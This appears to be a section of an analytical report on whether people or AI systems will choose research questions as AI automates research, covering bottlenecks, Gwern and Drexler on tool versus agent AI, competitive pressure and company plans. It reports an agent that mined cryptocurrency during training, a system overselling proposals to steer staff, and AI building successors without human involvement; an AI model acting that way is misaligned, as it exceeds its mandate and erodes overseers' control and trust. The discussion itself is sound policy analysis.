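One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A person who read its log at the end of the first day could have told it to keep looking. Suppose such a check pauses the run for half a day, and catching a bad direction saves five days of wasted work. The check then saves time on average if it catches a bad direction in more than one run in ten. The agent could also keep working while the person reads, which would remove most of the delay.

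Some warnings came from a separate AI reviewer that the agents had access to. In about 15 rounds, it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to start again with a different approach. More automated criticism might therefore not have helped unless a person or system had the authority to make an agent change course.

### Judgement, experiments or computing power

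Bisht and colleagues argue that human judgement limits the rate of scientific progress. A laboratory can run many computations at once, but people have to make judgements one at a time. Scientists also rarely attempt risky problems that take a long time to resolve, because steady output advances their careers.

The argument is stronger for one programme than for a whole field. A field can increase its supply of judgement by training and hiring more scientists, who can judge different questions at the same time. But choosing the next step of a single programme often requires knowing all the earlier results, and adding a second person may not speed up that decision.

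In the same appendix, they also argue that experiments are the limiting factor. In most applications of machine learning, they write, making a prediction takes more resources than checking it, but in science a laboratory experiment or precise simulation takes far more resources than the prediction it tests. They therefore expect more benefit from tools that make experiments faster or more accurate than from agents that link existing tools together.

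Both claims can be true in different laboratories, and the queues show which one applies. If 30 approved questions are waiting for furnace time in the battery laboratory, approving questions faster only lengthens the queue. If the furnace is idle because nobody has approved the next runs, human decisions are limiting the pace of research.

In AI research the scarce resource may be computing power. Cunningham and colleagues model whether AI that helps to improve AI could make progress keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

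- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much capability grows when algorithms become more efficient, which they put at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, so the second quantity must exceed 1/6.5. This means that a one-point rise on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9 per cent, which gives a product of about 0.59. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening, and stress how uncertain the inputs are.

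Relying on people to choose problems is only one of several possible bottlenecks in this model. If agents can do only part of the research, for example because they lack taste in choosing problems, people have to do the rest, and that limits overall progress. A shortage of computing power for experiments would have the same effect. The researchers cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. They say an attempt to measure how far labour and computing can replace each other was inconclusive.

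They suggest that companies could settle this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling computing power helped a lot but doubling researchers hardly helped, faster human decisions would be worth little.

### The same five days in different fields

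The next table compares four fields using the 100-day project. In each field, people spend 5 days choosing the question, and the rest of the work runs 100 times faster, except for fixed waits. The fixed waits are illustrative, since real projects vary widely.

The last column shows how much more often human-chosen projects must succeed to make up for the time people take. If one project in ten succeeds, each success takes ten projects on average, so choosing a better question can save more time than choosing a question faster.

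| Field | Fixed wait (days) | Total if people choose | Total if a machine chooses | Advantage people need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | About 6 times the success rate |
| AI research limited by computing power | 30 | 35.7 | 30.7 | 16 per cent higher |
| Wet-lab biology | 60 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 8 per cent higher |
| Clinical trials | 90 | 95.1 | 90.1 | 5 per cent higher |

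In mathematics, a machine could try six questions in the time people took to choose and finish one. People would need to choose far better questions to justify the wait, though somebody still has to decide which of the resulting theorems matter. Software is less uniform than the table suggests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the gain was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant. Some software work evidently doesn't speed up much, even though it involves no physical experiments.

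AI researchers can spend less time waiting for results by buying more processors and running experiments side by side, but a long training run still has to finish before they can learn from it. When processors are scarce, a poorly chosen experiment also takes them away from a better one.

In wet-lab biology, robots can handle samples around the clock, but cells still take time to grow and respond. Robin's developers could test only a handful of the drugs the system ranked, so choosing well mattered more than choosing quickly. If people choose even modestly better than an AI system, the improvement would be worth their time, and they can often choose the next experiment while the current one runs.

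Clinical trials are the extreme case, because researchers have to recruit patients and then follow them long enough to see benefits and harms. Ethics committees and regulators must also approve the work. These approvals protect patients, so a developer can't treat them as delays to remove, as it could a slow meeting about what to study.

In slow fields, choosing good questions matters much more than choosing them quickly. Suppose better selection raises the success rate of the trials in the table from 10 to 12 per cent. The average time per success falls by about 160 days, from 950 to 790, while people need only about 50 days to choose the questions for ten trials. If the machine had the 12 per cent success rate instead, the same arithmetic would favour letting it choose the questions.

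### Missed questions and better machine choices

Some evidence suggests that people overlook useful ideas. At Trip.com, the AI's most useful proposals were standard techniques in language and image processing that the search-ranking team had not used. Wu and Hsieh suspect that such teams read mostly within their own subfield. But the proposals were methods for reaching a goal that people had set, so they are only indirect evidence that people miss research questions.

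AI systems can propose some of the questions people miss while people still choose which to pursue. In the *Atria Dawn* records, participants rated 151 completed tasks as infeasible without AI, and people still selected the final goal in 95.4 per cent of them. But the developers found that most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already fixed, so AI systems probably supply few of the missing questions at present. If they supplied more, the remaining loss would be the good questions that people rejected.

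Machines might also become better than people at choosing research projects. Research agents have so far received low marks for novelty, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet, but a laboratory in a slow field might not notice when it did. Suppose 10 per cent of human-chosen projects succeed and 12 per cent of machine-chosen ones do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 projects of each kind. A mathematics group whose projects each took a day might manage that, especially if it ran several at once. A biology laboratory whose projects each took 65 days would need more than 130 years, even if it ran ten at a time.

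## Whether developers will keep humans in that role

Few laboratories could run the thousands of projects needed to find out whether people or machines choose better research questions, so most will decide on other grounds. Their rivals' choices may influence them more than any measurement. Some writers argue that competition will force developers to let machines choose the questions, even if every developer would rather leave the choice to people.

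### The argument from competition

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern distinguishes tool AIs, which give answers for people to act on, from agent AIs, which act by themselves. Gwern expects people who use agents to outcompete people who use tools, partly because a human step limits the speed of the whole process (Amdahl's law). As the other steps get faster, replacing the person becomes more valuable, until it is worth using a machine that is faster but does the job worse in other respects.

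Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which each player is a person using a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters contributed a lot by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games from about 2007. People now mostly prepare the programs' openings.

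Gwern also argues that agents learn more efficiently because they can choose what data to collect. Suppose the battery laboratory wants to know the lowest furnace temperature at which a garnet forms, to within 1 per cent of the furnace's range. Staff would need 99 evenly spaced runs if they fixed the temperatures in advance, but only seven if each run halved the range left open by the last. This is a strong reason to let a system choose its next experiment, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the question, because the seven runs are efficient only for somebody who wants to know that temperature.

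The essay adds a short proof that agents do at least as well as tools, because an agent that takes no actions is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also covers only performance on the task, so a laboratory worried about unauthorised purchases needn't accept the conclusion.

A cautious laboratory can lose business to a less cautious one. Suppose two companies compete for battery contracts worth 100 a year and split them equally if they work the same way. If only one lets software choose its research questions, its faster research wins it 70. Each company that delegates also causes expected damage of 10 to itself and 10 to its rival, perhaps through accidents that put customers off the whole industry. The table shows what one company earns.

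| | Rival keeps people | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps people** | 50 | 20 |
| **Company delegates** | 60 | 30 |

The company earns more by delegating, whether or not its rival delegates. The same is true of the rival, so both delegate and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept people.

A company gains by delegating only if the extra business (20) exceeds the damage the company does to itself (10). If delegating won just 5 extra, both companies would keep people without any agreement. Removing human problem-setters saves a lot of time in mathematics and little in clinical trials, so the pressure to delegate should be stronger in mathematics. A law that made each company pay a further 15 for the damage it causes would also change the choice, but only if it bound both companies.

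Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the gain to look large to the people deciding. In 2025 they cited an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has yet invested. They add that governments want military advantage, and that developers may persuade themselves that whatever serves their interests is right. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, companies also make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

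Bengio and colleagues conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope that safer designs such as Scientist AI will make coordination easier, because countries would give up less by agreeing to it. In the table's terms, a good non-agentic system would reduce the 20 that a company gains by delegating. Gwern accepts that law and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

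### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI can automate research without anyone building a single agent to run it. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, with some developing new services. Other writers had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to assign cancer research as one task. Different systems can develop techniques, model cells, run experiments and assess competing proposals, while people decide what to fund and what to try on patients. The law often requires this human oversight.

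To show that this needn't be slow, he separates three kinds of human involvement. Participation means working inside the research loop, which can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching for danger in order to step in. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so a company can keep both and still go as fast as a rival that has neither. (He limits this claim to basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, because he expects many applications to need extensive human involvement.)

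Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to give machines control of individual moves where fast reactions matter, as in missile defence and high-speed trading. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. A person in a hurry can choose among them by instinct. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks for slight benefits.

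Gwern's chess example fits this reply. People no longer choose the moves, which must be made against a clock, but they still prepare openings beforehand. When a research project takes months, choosing its question is more like preparing an opening. In mathematics, a project might take a day and its result might determine the next question, so guidance would have to happen during the work, as choosing moves does.

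The quality of the list matters too. Suppose the battery system proposes a line of work that would yield 40 units of progress if staff adopted it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will. If developers reward the system for the progress that follows from its advice, its expected reward is 12 units. Overselling the proposal until the chance reaches 60 per cent would raise that to 24. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if people followed it. The reward is then 40 units however likely staff are to accept the proposal, so the system gains nothing by overselling. But he concedes that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing over systems whose advice is good, in which case people would still choose from the list, but the system would be steering their choices.

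Drexler also expects training to remove activities unrelated to a system's task, because they waste resources. ROME, the software-writing agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, is some evidence against relying on this. He could reply that developers would remove such behaviour because it is wasteful, but they would have to notice it first.

Bounded services can also become parts of an agent. Drexler says people could use comprehensive AI services to build powerful agents, and he hopes other services would provide protection. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly argues that people could probably turn tools into badly aligned agents using the methods that produce good ones. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judges that his model still fits reality "quite well", though language models differ greatly from what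 he anticipated.

Drexler's argument mostly shows that companies can afford to keep people as problem-setters, and Gwern's mostly shows that some will choose not to. Whether the other companies then have to follow depends on how much business they would lose by keeping people in that role, which neither writer estimates.

### What developers and funders plan

In 2025 OpenAI set two targets for automating its own research. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted systems that work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028.

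OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first target. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. For 2028, OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". The post does not commit to people still setting the priorities then, and supervision could involve much less than that.

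OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work. One category, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It was still a minimal share of the output in August 2026. This is consistent with people setting the priorities, but it is weak evidence because an agent can recommend a project in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code for it.

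Altman and Pachocki (2026) make a firmer statement in *Built for broad benefit*, published that June. They write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". They expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with" its staff by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* interprets this as a retreat from full automation, and leaves open whether the reasons are technical or social. The commitment is also vague about how specific people's decisions would be, since someone could decide that better batteries are worth having and leave every research question to a machine.

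At Anthropic, people keep this role partly because the company's models are not yet good at it. *When AI builds itself*, a post by the company, reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. The post compares this to a career in which new employees fix faults that others have described, more experienced ones investigate broad problems in their own way, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

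Claude is moving up the middle of that ladder quickly. *RSI Is the New AGI* relays Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, which solved under 20 per cent of open-ended problems in September 2025 and 76 per cent in May 2026. People had set those problems, so the figures are weak evidence about the top of the ladder. If people still choose the goals mainly because models lack the skill, that reason will weaken as the models improve.

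Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, AI stays less capable than the best human engineers. In another, which the company considers most likely, work keeps accelerating while people remain in control of developing new models. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes people in this third future as overseers of a virtual laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's warning that each version of Claude could then build the next "without human involvement". Anthropic calls this outcome "not inevitable", but also says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI.

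These are companies' forecasts about themselves, and the companies have an interest in sounding both capable and responsible. Records of how people use the tools are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The agent also did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. But people normally start a coding session with a task in mind, so the study was unlikely to find agents setting their own goals.

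Bisht and colleagues list two public funders, the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), among the bodies funding autonomous AI researchers. This funding doesn't by itself remove humans from setting problems, because a funder can still limit its money to a field or a stated purpose. The public body would then set the area and the system would set the questions, as at level 4 of King's scale.

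### Pauses and agreements

OpenAI showed in 2026 that it could stop work on its most advanced models. After the Hugging Face attack, it shut down the service that its training runs depended on, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

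The August restrictions had little effect on research as a whole. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to training models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the total for the training work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concludes that computing power will move to other uses when new controls are introduced. Restricting one model therefore changes what the company studies, but does not settle whether people or software choose the replacement work.

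Developers have called for ways to slow AI development that would apply to their rivals too. Altman and Pachocki write that commercial and national incentives are "hard to escape", and want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wants companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models start building their successors, and notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure makes a slowdown hard to monitor or enforce.

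Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. Quartz commented that his essay was also good marketing for the company. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a talking tree that takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right about their speed, companies will decide in practice what role humans have before any law does.

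In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed later that month covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures reserves the choice of research questions for people, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows all its own controls even if its software picks every question.

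A slowdown could still indirectly help keep humans choosing research questions. If every company is waiting for a safety review, each gains less from the days it would save by having AI choose the questions.

### Keeping the mission or only the signature

Developers could keep people in charge of a programme's overall purpose and let machines choose the subsidiary questions. This is the most likely outcome if current trends continue, because it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want and would slow research only slightly. It also resembles how people already use coding agents.

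The human role may shrink anyway, because people will have to ask broader questions as agents do more of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but direct agents would have about two and a half hours for each agent-workday. At 100 agent-workdays, the same researcher would have less than five minutes. Nobody can write a new question every five minutes, so each question would have to cover far more work, and the system would fill in the details.

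People can also keep full authority and still let the tools shape their choices. Bisht and colleagues describe the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. They think AI encourages this because it needs problems with numerical scores and plentiful data. Researchers end up asking what they can do with the tool instead of what their field needs. A lab head who always picks conductivity because the software handles it well still sets the problems on paper, so the software's influence would not break any pledge to keep people in charge.

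In the weakest form of human control, the system picks the research question and a person signs off on it. A company might keep the signature because customers, insurers or regulators want somebody to be responsible, and because approval without scrutiny takes only minutes. Gwern sees signs of such approval in the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to find enough pilots and operational pressure was turning the people in control into rubber stamps. A law requiring that "a human decides" could also lead to approval without scrutiny, since a signature would satisfy it.

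Companies could show the difference by recording who proposed each question, which alternatives people rejected, and how often they changed the system's first choice. The *Atria Dawn* records already do part of this for one model's development. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI, and such reports could include these figures. If people rejected or rewrote almost none of the questions, that could mean either that the questions were good or that reviewers weren't checking them carefully, so a company would also need to test its reviewers, for example by planting flaws for them to find.
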